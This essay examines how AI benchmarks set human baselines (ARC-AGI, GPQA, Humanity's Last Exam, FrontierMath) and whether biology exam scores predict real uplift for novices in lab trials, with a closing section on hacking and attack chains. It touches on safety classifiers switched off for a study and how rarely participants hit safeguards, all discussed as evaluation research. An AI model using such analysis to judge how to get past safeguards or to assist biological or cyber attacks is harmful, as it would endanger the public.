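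Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, challenges METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. On 228 tasks, Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As a result, the growth in earlier models' horizons looks more impressive than it was. The problem matters less for comparing the latest models, whose horizons are all well above 30 minutes.

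Outsiders often can't check tests of dangerous abilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that companies' model reports frequently omit basic details of these tests. For instance, OpenAI changed a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open questions, so readers couldn't compare the score with earlier ones unless they knew what had changed. McCaslin and colleagues propose a reporting standard for chemistry and biology tests, under which a company would state in advance which results would suggest or rule out a dangerous ability, describe any people it used for comparison, and give the number of runs and the uncertainty.

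Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies show these to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement. METR's review of Anthropic worked in much the same way, but its weakness was that Anthropic decided what the public could see. The company removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR acknowledges that readers therefore have to trust its judgment more than they should.

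## Which people set the human score

A programming task can count as 40 hours of human work or as four, depending on whether METR times a contractor who is new to the code or someone who maintains it. Every benchmark that compares models with people has a similar problem, because the human score depends on whom researchers recruit, how they pay them, how much time they give them and how they combine the results.

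ARC-AGI-3 is a good case to examine closely, because ARC Prize has published a lot about the people it tested.

### Two out of ten

The foundation brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions. They made 2,893 attempts in total at 414 candidate games, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. They were not told that the test was related to AI. Each person could try a game only once, because a second attempt would partly measure memory. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that thousands of plays by online visitors were no use for measuring first attempts, because some visitors may have practised before logging in.

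If fewer than two of a game's ten players finished it, the game went back to its developer for changes. This rule still lets in some games that most people can't finish. With ten randomly chosen players, a game that one person in ten can finish has a 26% chance of passing on the first try, and a game that one person in five can finish has a 62% chance. The developer of a rejected game can also adjust it and try again.

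The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is true by construction, because ARC Prize left out any game that its panel had not shown humans could solve. In *momom2's shortform*, momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking" (choosing an analysis because it gives the desired result), and objects that the paper doesn't analyse how many people solve each game or what the average person scores. The accusation is too strong, because ARC Prize states the two-in-ten rule openly and needs some such rule to show that its games are possible without training. But the missing analysis matters, and anyone can now do it for the 25 public games.

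### How often one person finishes a game

ARC Prize has released 342 plays of the public games. Players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten players finished the easiest game, r11l, while only two of 14 finished bp35. Six of 13 finished ls20, the game with the shape-changing key. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. One game accounts for 54 of the plays, but counting every game equally gives a similar average completion rate of 45%.

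The rate is probably lower on the private games used for official scores, because the designers made those games harder for both people and models.

But 42% may understate what people can do if they care enough. Participants got a fixed fee of $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. They played about nine games in a session, so even someone who won them all would have earned only about a quarter of their pay from winning. Participants who got stuck had good reason to move on to an easier game. Half of the unsuccessful attempts ended within six minutes, although the time limit was 20 minutes, with a hard stop at 30. The foundation presumably raised the completion rate a little by throwing out the sessions of some participants who rushed through games with little effort, and by counting a play as an attempt only if it had more than 30 actions.

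ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula gives partial credit to people who don't finish a game, but it caps their score. For five of the public games, exactly ten people played and the dataset lists how many levels each one completed. Given the cap, those players could have averaged at most 67%, however efficiently they played. Their real average was almost certainly lower, because many people who complete a level need more actions than the baseline. These five games were also easier than most, with 56% of plays ending in a win.

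So a typical visitor to the testing centre would score well below the 100% that the official scale assigns to humans. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness may already be higher than a typical visitor's score, particularly as Astra earned it on the private games, which are harder. Nobody can check this without records of people playing those games.

### From the second-best player to the median finisher

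To score efficiency, ARC Prize also has to choose which player's action count to use as the human baseline. In April it switched from the second-best player to the median one (the slower of the middle two if the number of players is even), which can change a model's score substantially.

Suppose ten people try a level and five complete it, in 20, 24, 30, 45 and 70 actions. A model completes it in 60. The baseline is 24 under the March rule, which gives the model a score of 16% for the level, and 30 under the April rule, which gives it 25%.

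Claude Opus 4.6's total score doubled from 0.25% to 0.50%. The foundation also raised the maximum score per level, but that could add at most 15% to the score for a level. Most of the doubling must therefore come from the new baseline, unless ARC Prize also ran the model again or changed the games. When scores are this low, a handful of levels can decide which model leads, and the order of the models changed too. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in March with 0.37% but was second after the change, with 0.40%.

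The new baseline reflects more typical human play, as ARC Prize says, but only in part, because the median covers only the people who completed the level. In the example above, the five who gave up do not affect the baseline, and the "median" player came third out of ten. Where only two or three people complete a level, the median finisher is the second-best player, so the April change made no difference. This applies to the last level of five of the public games.

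The same point applies to the finding that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize reports that, with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the median person. If ARC Prize had counted everyone who tried, the median person would not have finished the last level of most public games, and Astra's lead would look larger.

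People and models played under similar but not identical conditions. Both got the same short prompt and the same list of controls, but a model in the Standard harness can write notes and carry them through the game, whereas the human players had no scratch pad. This difference is fair if notes count as part of a model's memory. But a player may have to remember what seven kinds of coloured block do, so the lack of a scratch pad arguably put people at a disadvantage.

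### One person or a whole panel

Other tests show the same large difference between an average participant and a group whose successes are pooled:

| Test | Average participant or team | Solved by at least one or two of them |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (H-ARC study) | 76% of training puzzles, 64% of evaluation puzzles | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 42% | 100% |
| FrontierMath contest | 19% | 35% |

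Pooling a panel's results can produce a near-perfect score even if no one on the panel is outstanding. If nine people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a puzzle, the chance that at least two will is 99.6%. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, which lowers that figure, but the designers also remove puzzles the panel fails to solve, which raises the score.

Crediting "humans" with every puzzle that anyone in the group solved is the human version of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A fair comparison for the panel would be a pool of ten models, with a puzzle counted as solved if at least two of them solved it.

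On ARC-AGI-2, for example, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). That is about 30 points above the average test-taker's 60% and almost 10 points below the panel's 100%. A newspaper could correctly report either that AI has overtaken people on these puzzles or that it still falls short, depending on which human score it used.

The choice between the panel's 100% and the average depends partly on how the 100% was reached. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that two people, out of nine or ten on average, had to solve each task at least in part. About a third of the tasks have more than one test grid, and a person who solved one of these grids within two attempts counted as one of the two. The post's author knows of nobody who has solved all 120 of the tasks used to score models, and doubts that anyone could. If that is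 right, no individual could match the panel's score, and the average is the better guide to what one person can do. The best individual's score would also be useful, but it doesn't seem to be public.

The human score depends on who is recruited as well as on pooling. ARC Prize lists a human score of 98% for ARC-AGI-1, which comes from people with degrees in science and engineering. H-ARC, a 2024 study by Solim LeGris and colleagues, recruited 1,729 people online and gave each of them a few puzzles, with three attempts per puzzle. They averaged 76% on the easier training set and 64% on the evaluation set. Even with that many participants, the researchers could only place the true average on the evaluation set between 56% and 69%. The graduates and the online participants tried different sets of puzzles, so education doesn't explain all of the difference between their scores. Still, a model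 that scored 80% would have looked superhuman compared with the online participants, despite falling well short of the graduates.

Epoch AI tried to establish a human score for FrontierMath by holding a contest in 2025. About 40 people, a mix of outstanding mathematics students and subject experts, worked in eight teams with internet access. They had four and a half hours for 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and at least one team solved 35% of them when the teams' results were combined. OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%, which was above the average team's score but below the combined score.

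Time probably limited the teams more than ability did. They had less than 12 minutes per problem, while a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist hours. Epoch also thought the contest problems were harder than the benchmark as a whole, and guessed that a fair human score on the full set would be between 30% and 50%. A range that wide is reasonable, but it lets a company claim, and a critic deny, that a model scoring within it has passed the human level.

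Instead of picking a single number for the human score, researchers can report where a model ranks among the people tested. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) does this with a detective board game in which players read evidence piece by piece and answer questions in their own words. Over nine months of 2025, models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to about the top 5%. This result still depends on who was in the group, but it shows that the models had passed most of the people in it and not all of them, which an average or pooled score can't show. ARC Prize could publish the same kind of figure for its games, since it has every player's moves.

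### When experts disagree with the answer key

Specialists are an imperfect reference point even in fields such as organic chemistry, where questions have right answers. In GPQA, specialists who had not written the questions answered about 65% of them correctly. Skilled outsiders with web access answered about 34% correctly, after spending more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have given them 25%.

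Some of the experts' wrong answers were slips that they recognized afterwards, and excluding these raises their score to 74%. The rest could be due to faulty questions or to gaps in the experts' knowledge, since a doctorate in chemistry doesn't cover all of chemistry.

Scores are harder to interpret on GPQA Diamond, the subset that companies usually report, because the designers chose its questions based on the original experts' and outsiders' answers. As a result, those experts scored about 81% and the outsiders about 22%, which is worse than guessing. New experts recruited by OpenAI in 2024 scored about 70% on the same questions. Their score is the better one to compare with a model's, because nobody used their answers to pick the questions.

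Live Science reports that experts score 90% on Humanity's Last Exam but gives no source. The figure had already appeared in *Why AI Still Score Low on Humanity's Last Exam* (Bronsdon, 2025), a blog post for a company that sells AI testing software. The post credits the figure to the benchmark's "research findings" but cites no experiment. It attributes the 90% to graduate students in one place and to experts in another, and it gives the leading models less than 30% in some paragraphs and more than 80% in others. Neither article says who took the exam, which questions they answered or how long they had.

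Phan and colleagues describe a significant gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but they give no human score in their abstract or introduction. The 90% is not based on any known measurement, and no one should use it as a baseline until someone measures how experts score. The earlier calculation that the best model of February 2026 had reached 54% of the experts' level is no better supported.

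The 90% figure may also be too high. In the organizers' final audit, experts disputed about 15% of the answers, and a specialist who disagreed with the key that often would score at most 85% or so. On GPQA, specialists who had not written the questions got a third of them wrong, and many questions on Humanity's Last Exam are narrower. For example, an ornithologist who did not submit the hummingbird question may have to look up the answer.

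### What researchers should report about the people

Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines in 2025 and concluded that the methods behind them were usually neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims of "superhuman" performance. They recommend treating a baseline as an experiment. Researchers should decide in advance which population they want to describe, recruit people who represent it, give them and the model the same questions under comparable conditions, and report how uncertain the result is. McCaslin and colleagues cite the review when they warn that a company's safety documents may describe a model as "above human average" without specifying those people's level of expertise.

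McCaslin and colleagues turned similar advice into rules in STREAM, their reporting standard. A company that uses a human baseline should describe:

- who the people were and how it recruited them
- their scores, and any differences between their test and the model's
- how it got them to perform, which would include their pay, time and tools

A company with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer another point of comparison. This rule is sensible because requiring a human score in every case would encourage companies to run quick tests on a few colleagues.

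ARC-AGI-3 does well by these rules, even though they were not written for games. ARC Prize describes its recruitment, payment, time limits and exclusions, and publishes individual plays. The 90% figure for Humanity's Last Exam meets none of the rules. Companies' own reports fell between the two. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found that all three included several of the recommended details, though often inconsistently, and that a few were missing from all three.

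STREAM covers how a company describes a test, not whether the test was any good. A company could therefore report a human baseline in full detail even if the people tested, such as schoolchildren, were not a relevant comparison.

### Which people matter for which risk

When assessing whether a model will help someone do harm, the most relevant human score comes from people who might misuse it, working with the tools they already have. The developers' own thresholds support this choice, since several of them name novices or expert teams. Comparing the model with specialists such as virologists tests the narrower question of whether it could replace an expert adviser. The average person's exam score is of little use here, except to show how much a novice could gain.

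A model that acts harmfully on its own would have to do work that few people can do, such as taking over a company's network. Most people would make almost no progress on that, so a model could easily beat them and still pose no threat. Professionals who attack or defend networks are a better reference. ARC Prize would object that comparing models with professionals rewards training on known tasks, and that independence in unfamiliar surroundings is better measured against untrained people who are new to a task. Both comparisons seem useful, because an attack on a real company involves familiar techniques and some surprises.

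An employer deciding whether to replace human work with a model cares about the person it would otherwise hire. This favors comparing models with typical workers in the job, including those who are slow or give up, rather than with a panel or the best performer. METR's contractors are a reasonable stand-in for a new employee but a poor one for somebody with years on the project. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer a well-educated adult as the comparison, while ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill that a human can acquire. The pooled score suits ARC Prize's definition better than it suits a hiring decision, because a system that is supposed to be able to learn whatever people can learn can fairly be tested on a game that only two of ten people finished without training.

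The firm with the invoices needs to know the error rate of its present process, in which a clerk enters the figures and a colleague may check them. Kelly and colleagues require 16 right answers out of 16, a standard that isn't based on human performance. Their human testers' average of 90.8% can't stand in for the firm's error rate, because the testers were not clerks, nobody checked their work, and they did not stand to lose money on an invoice. A model that beats these testers could still make more mistakes than the firm's accounts department does now.

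## Whether high exam scores mean a model can help someone do harm

The best evidence comes from biology. Researchers have tested models on hazardous knowledge, compared them with working virologists, and watched novices use them at a computer and in a laboratory. The models did very well on the exams. But novices who used them in the laboratory were no more likely to complete the main series of tasks than novices who had only the internet.

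### From a right answer to a working experiment

To make a biological weapon, a person would have to know the relevant biology, plan the work, have the practical skill to carry it out, find out why experiments fail, and get materials and a laboratory. A right answer on an exam is mainly evidence of knowledge.

In a made-up example, a novice has a 20% chance of getting the knowledge and the plan right, and then a 10% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, so the overall chance of success is 2%. If a model raises the 20% to 80% but doesn't improve practical skill, the overall chance rises to 8%, four times as high. It can't exceed 10% without better practical skill, however much the model helps with knowledge and planning. A lack of practical skill can therefore be the main obstacle even when a model's knowledge adds to the risk.

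Four tests cover different parts of this process. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge related to weapons. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025) is about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial.

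| Test | Who takes part | Steps it covers |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Models | Knowledge |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Models and virologists | Knowledge and troubleshooting, in writing |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices with and without models | Knowledge, planning and troubleshooting, at a computer |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices with and without models | Knowledge, planning, troubleshooting and practical skill |

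None of the four tests whether someone could actually obtain the materials or set up a laboratory.

### Questions close to the dangerous ones

Humanity's Last Exam banned questions about weapons. For the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, Li and colleagues instead had specialists write four-choice questions about knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms part of it. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. The benchmark cost more than $200,000 and initially had 4,157 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, lists 3,668, of which 1,273 are about biology.

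Li and colleagues also checked whether the public questions were a good stand-in for the 122 biology questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. They privately gave the sensitive questions to two models, and both scored about as well on them as on the public ones. This was true both before and after the researchers used a technique called unlearning to delete hazardous knowledge from the models. The public questions therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to how a model would do on more dangerous questions of the same kind, though not to whether it could help anyone carry out an experiment.

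Li and colleagues warn that high scores are less informative than low ones. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but one with a high score may be unable to combine its knowledge into the sequence of steps needed to make a weapon. Low scores were already becoming rare in 2024. Zephyr-7B, a small model that anyone could download, got 65.5% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for guessing.

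### Virologists in their own specialties

The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to laboratory work. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a picture, and the designers tried to write questions whose answers nobody could find online. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) consider it much more informative than WMDP, where many questions remind them of a science quiz. They report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, writes for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts on questions in their specialties.

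Virologists who averaged 22% may still have judged most of the individual statements correctly. In the format that Zhang and colleagues describe, each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the correct ones. If judgments are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time will get a six-statement question entirely right only about 22% of the time. Someone who judges 91% of the statements correctly will get about 57% of such questions right, which is close to the 55% to 61% that Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports for recent models. A fairly small advantage on each statement can therefore more than double the final score.

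Companies don't always use the same version of the test. Hindustan Times says it has 322 questions, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the total as 279 and covers only the 107 that need no images. The report also describes the test as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge", not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

Even in a written question about troubleshooting, an expert has already noticed that something is wrong, picked out the relevant details and described them in the right technical terms, so the test-taker doesn't have to. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may not know what to ask, or may fail to recognize a wrong answer. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks in which a model has to interpret raw laboratory data. OpenAI argues that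 existing benchmarks, built around images chosen for scientific papers, may not reflect how ambiguous everyday results are.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues measured uplift in written and computer work with eight sets of biology tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions over two months, switching between tasks with models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who could program but were new to biology, typically did one longer computer task each.

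Zhang and colleagues summarize the result by saying that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. This figure is a ratio of odds, so readers who take it as a ratio of scores will overestimate the improvement. Accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%, which is still a large improvement.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for experts. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests for which the study had expert scores. The comparison probably favors the novices, because they had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

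On most of the tests, the best model did better by itself than the novices did with its help. On a molecular biology test, for instance, the best model scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. The researchers suggest that novices sometimes relied on the models too little. A company that looked only at the model's own score would overestimate how well a novice could do with it, even on a written test.

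Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with models got 27.8% of its questions right, while the best model alone got 21.1%. Working with a person may help a model on questions like these, but some of the apparent benefit may have come from published answers. A few participants found the exam's published questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

Models also gave no measurable advantage on a long virology design task in which every participant received the key scientific paper. Novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. The researchers suspect that providing the paper removed the need to search for it, which would mean that some of the uplift on other tasks came from models helping novices find the right source. However, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is weak evidence either way.

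### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had at most ten participants or were short. In the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that the nonprofit Active Site ran for the study.

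The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. They chose models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, partly for their scores on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test. The companies' safety classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were switched off, so the models may have helped participants more than the public versions would help a malicious user. Every participant had four hours of training in using models before the random assignment.

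The participants had to complete five tasks, which ranged from accurate pipetting to producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Together the tasks resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a stock list that included useless ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used models.

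The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus:

| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended almost every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

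Only the last difference is statistically significant. The researchers made several such comparisons, so it could still be a matter of luck.

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could also have made success less likely. They calculated an 85.5% probability that models helped at least a little. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

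People with models also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of people with models than without got that far. Even so, participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People with models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without them became more confident that a model would have helped.

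### Did the exams exaggerate the danger?

Many people who work on biological risk had expected a larger effect. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27% of the people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The result supports the view that a lack of practical skill is the main obstacle and that exams exaggerate the danger because they don't test that skill. Before the trial, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had reviewed earlier studies, described many of them as speculative, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

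But the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The interval for the main result includes a success rate up to 2.62 times as high with models, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The trial team writes in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". The result supports that conclusion if "large" means something like a fivefold increase, but not if it means a doubling.

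A real attacker would also work under different conditions from the participants, who had eight weeks, couldn't ask other people for help and weren't allowed to study the tasks outside the laboratory. A determined person could take longer and find better ways to use the models, so the trial may understate how much models can help. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately, whereas an attacker would have to complete one continuous project.

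### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested the natural assumption that novices in the trial got good advice from the models but lacked the skill to follow it. They and other researchers at SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the Virology Capabilities Test, and the research institute RAND reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task.

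Many people in the group with models had plans that could not have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 people in this group as having asked for the right materials, and because only 12 of them succeeded, the hands-on work looked like the main difficulty. But many of the 56 had asked for a mixture of right and wrong pieces of DNA. According to their notebooks, 27 people used the wrong combination in their last attempt (including four whom the original analysis had already counted as wrong), and another four used the wrong method. That leaves 29 people with a plan that could have worked, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded.

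Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes, and not only a lack of practical skill, held the novices back. Choosing the pieces and the method requires no manual skill, and the models often gave wrong advice about these choices. The people who made a wrong plan might have failed in the laboratory anyway, so the 41% figure probably overstates how well the whole group would have done with good advice. The finding also counts against the exams, because models that could beat most virologists on troubleshooting questions gave bad advice on an ordinary planning decision when a novice asked.

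Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. This is reasonable, but no comparable laboratory trial with newer models seems to have appeared yet.

Other tests suggest that newer models still have trouble planning a complete experiment. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether models can plan a complete piece of routine DNA work. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. On the part of the test that requires a full protocol, it solved 27% of the tasks on a single attempt, and it failed 14 of the 50 tasks on all ten attempts. It rarely failed because it lacked basic knowledge. Many of its failures were near misses, with errors that an experienced biologist would have caught in a routine check.

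The ten attempts produced a working plan for 36 of the 50 tasks, but a novice with ten plausible plans may have to try each one in the laboratory to find the one that works, which takes time and materials. The trial's co-author Joe Torres said in the news feature that models often quickly produced answers "that looked plausible but were wrong".

### How hard practical skill is to learn

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), who also work at SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people rely too much on laboratory inexperience as a safeguard. They say the term “tacit knowledge”, meaning know-how that is hard to put into words, lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision and weeks without, whereas learning to explain a completely new kind of failure takes years. In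 their view, the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

The trial gives this argument some support. More than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells, which surprised the researchers, who had expected this to depend on tacit knowledge usually learned from a mentor. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, even though they had a well-equipped laboratory and nearly eight weeks to practise. Individual skills may therefore be fairly easy to learn while the whole sequence remains difficult.

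Machines could also do some of the manual work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a model wrote programs for a laboratory robot that assembled pieces of DNA, and all three experiments succeeded. The model made errors in its programs but fixed them after receiving the error messages. This was a small test of one routine procedure, and the researchers supplied the robot and the laboratory. Still, it shows that a model can sometimes make up for a person's lack of manual skill without teaching them the skill, an ability that an exam score would not reveal.

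### How developers use the scores

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It did not claim to have shown that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people with a basic technical background cause harm, but said that, given the model's improving knowledge and abilities, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests of eight developers the following month and judged Anthropic's decision largely justified. Automatically graded exams made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg think that a low score on these exams is good evidence of low risk but that a high score is hard to interpret. In their view, the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make weapons, but were also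 too limited to rule this out. Four of the eight developers (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk.

While models did worse than experts, this asymmetry let developers use exam scores to argue that a model was safe to release. As Righetti points out, models now outperform experts on most of the biology exams, so developers can no longer rely on exams alone.

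Developers also run their own studies of uplift, which can be hard to interpret. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested how much the model helped people plan to acquire biological weapons, and treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. People using only the internet scored 25%. Five times that is 125%, so no result could have reached the threshold if scores were capped at 100%. Ho and Berg couldn't tell from the published description whether scores had that cap.

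Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a study that included 33 biologists with PhD-level training. Their written plans for a catastrophic biological scenario scored 0.64 when they had access to models and 0.37 when they had only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable. The result matters because experts already have the practical skills that novices lack. But the scores are for written plans rather than laboratory work, and there don't seem to be any laboratory trials of how much models help experts.

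AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes developers for rarely explaining how they get from test results to conclusions about safety. For example, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it didn't explain how it had reached that conclusion or which results would change its mind. Readers who agree that a score is high therefore still can't check the company's decision about safeguards.

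The safeguards also need testing. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the novices with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them, and conclude that the safeguards do little to reduce dangerous use. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a participant who didn't mention a difficulty hasn't necessarily defeated a safeguard. The participants were also answering test questions, and a model might respond differently to someone who openly asked for help with a weapon.

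METR's post proposes running large trials about every six months to check what the exam scores mean in practice. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions. Righetti considers cost a smaller obstacle than finding skilled staff. Timing is also a problem. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and developers launched four new leading models while the trial was running.

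According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a larger, fivefold uplift in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently thought that much of the risk depends on things other than novices' success in the laboratory. But a doubling would still be serious for an event that could kill a great many people.

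Righetti argues that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because safeguards take months to build. His proposal for periodic trials assumes that a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release if a trial finds a problem. That works if people can use the model only through the company's service. Once a company has let people download a model, it can't take the copies back, so a trial result six months later would come too late.

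## Whether a remaining gap with ordinary people means low risk

OpenAI's o3, among the strongest models available in April 2025, solved about 3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, while ordinary people averaged 60%. This gap can seem reassuring because the puzzles require no special knowledge, so a system that fails nearly all of them lacks an ability that most people have. If an AI system would need that ability to do serious harm, serious harm is some way off.

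In a careful version of this argument, a model that can't solve the puzzles is certainly not AGI, though a model could solve all of them and still fall far short of a person.

ARC Prize argues that the missing ability matters outside its games. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as a test of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and argues that real-world tasks make the same demands on agents. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation argues that models are still tied to the tasks their developers trained them on, although they now learn how to reason about those tasks as well as the answers. It says even the latest reasoning models "remain bottlenecked by human intelligence".

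The foundation uses these points to explain why models fall short of AGI, and doesn't claim that this makes them safe. To conclude that the risk is low, we also have to assume that dangerous tasks require the ability the puzzles test, and that the gap will close slowly enough for people to prepare.

The gap on ARC-AGI-2 closed quickly. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, 15 months after o3 scored 3%. Anyone who had planned to start work on safeguards once models caught up with ordinary people would have had little time to do it.

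ARC Prize's account of models also casts doubt on the assumption about dangerous tasks. Hacking meets both of the foundation's conditions for automation, which are enough knowledge of the field and an exact check on the answers. Programmers and security researchers have published a great deal about how software fails, and an attack either gets into a system or it doesn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes ExploitGym, a public test in which a model has to read a secret stored outside the area it is allowed to use, so producing the secret proves that it broke in. Under ARC Prize's theory, a model that can't work out the rules of a strange game could therefore still be a good hacker.

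Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and thinks the model's hacking skill probably comes from general improvements. If so, skills such as programming carried over to hacking, a related and dangerous field. A regulator who watched for spending on hacking data would have missed the improvement.

The argument that a remaining gap means low risk is stronger for biology. An experiment may take days to fail, and no program can reliably identify the cause for the model. Progress there would be slower under ARC Prize's theory, which fits the poor results of the laboratory trial. But the foundation also thinks many scientific fields, including drug discovery, are highly automatable, so its theory offers only limited reassurance.

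### A chain with one weak step

If a dangerous task requires something that models do badly, how much protection this gives depends on whether a person is there to help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and that a model has an independent 95% chance of completing each step except one, where its chance is only 20%.

| How the attacker carries out the ten steps | Chance that all ten succeed |
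|---|---|
| Model alone, 95% on every step | 60% |
| Model alone, 20% on one step | 13% |
| Model alone, with up to five tries at the weak step | 42% |
| Model with a person who does the weak step | 63% |

The last figure assumes that the person always gets the weak step right. A single weakness that ruins the plans of a system acting alone can make almost no difference to a criminal who uses the same system as a tool. Even without a person, the model regains much of its lost chance of success if it can tell that the step has failed and try again without penalty.

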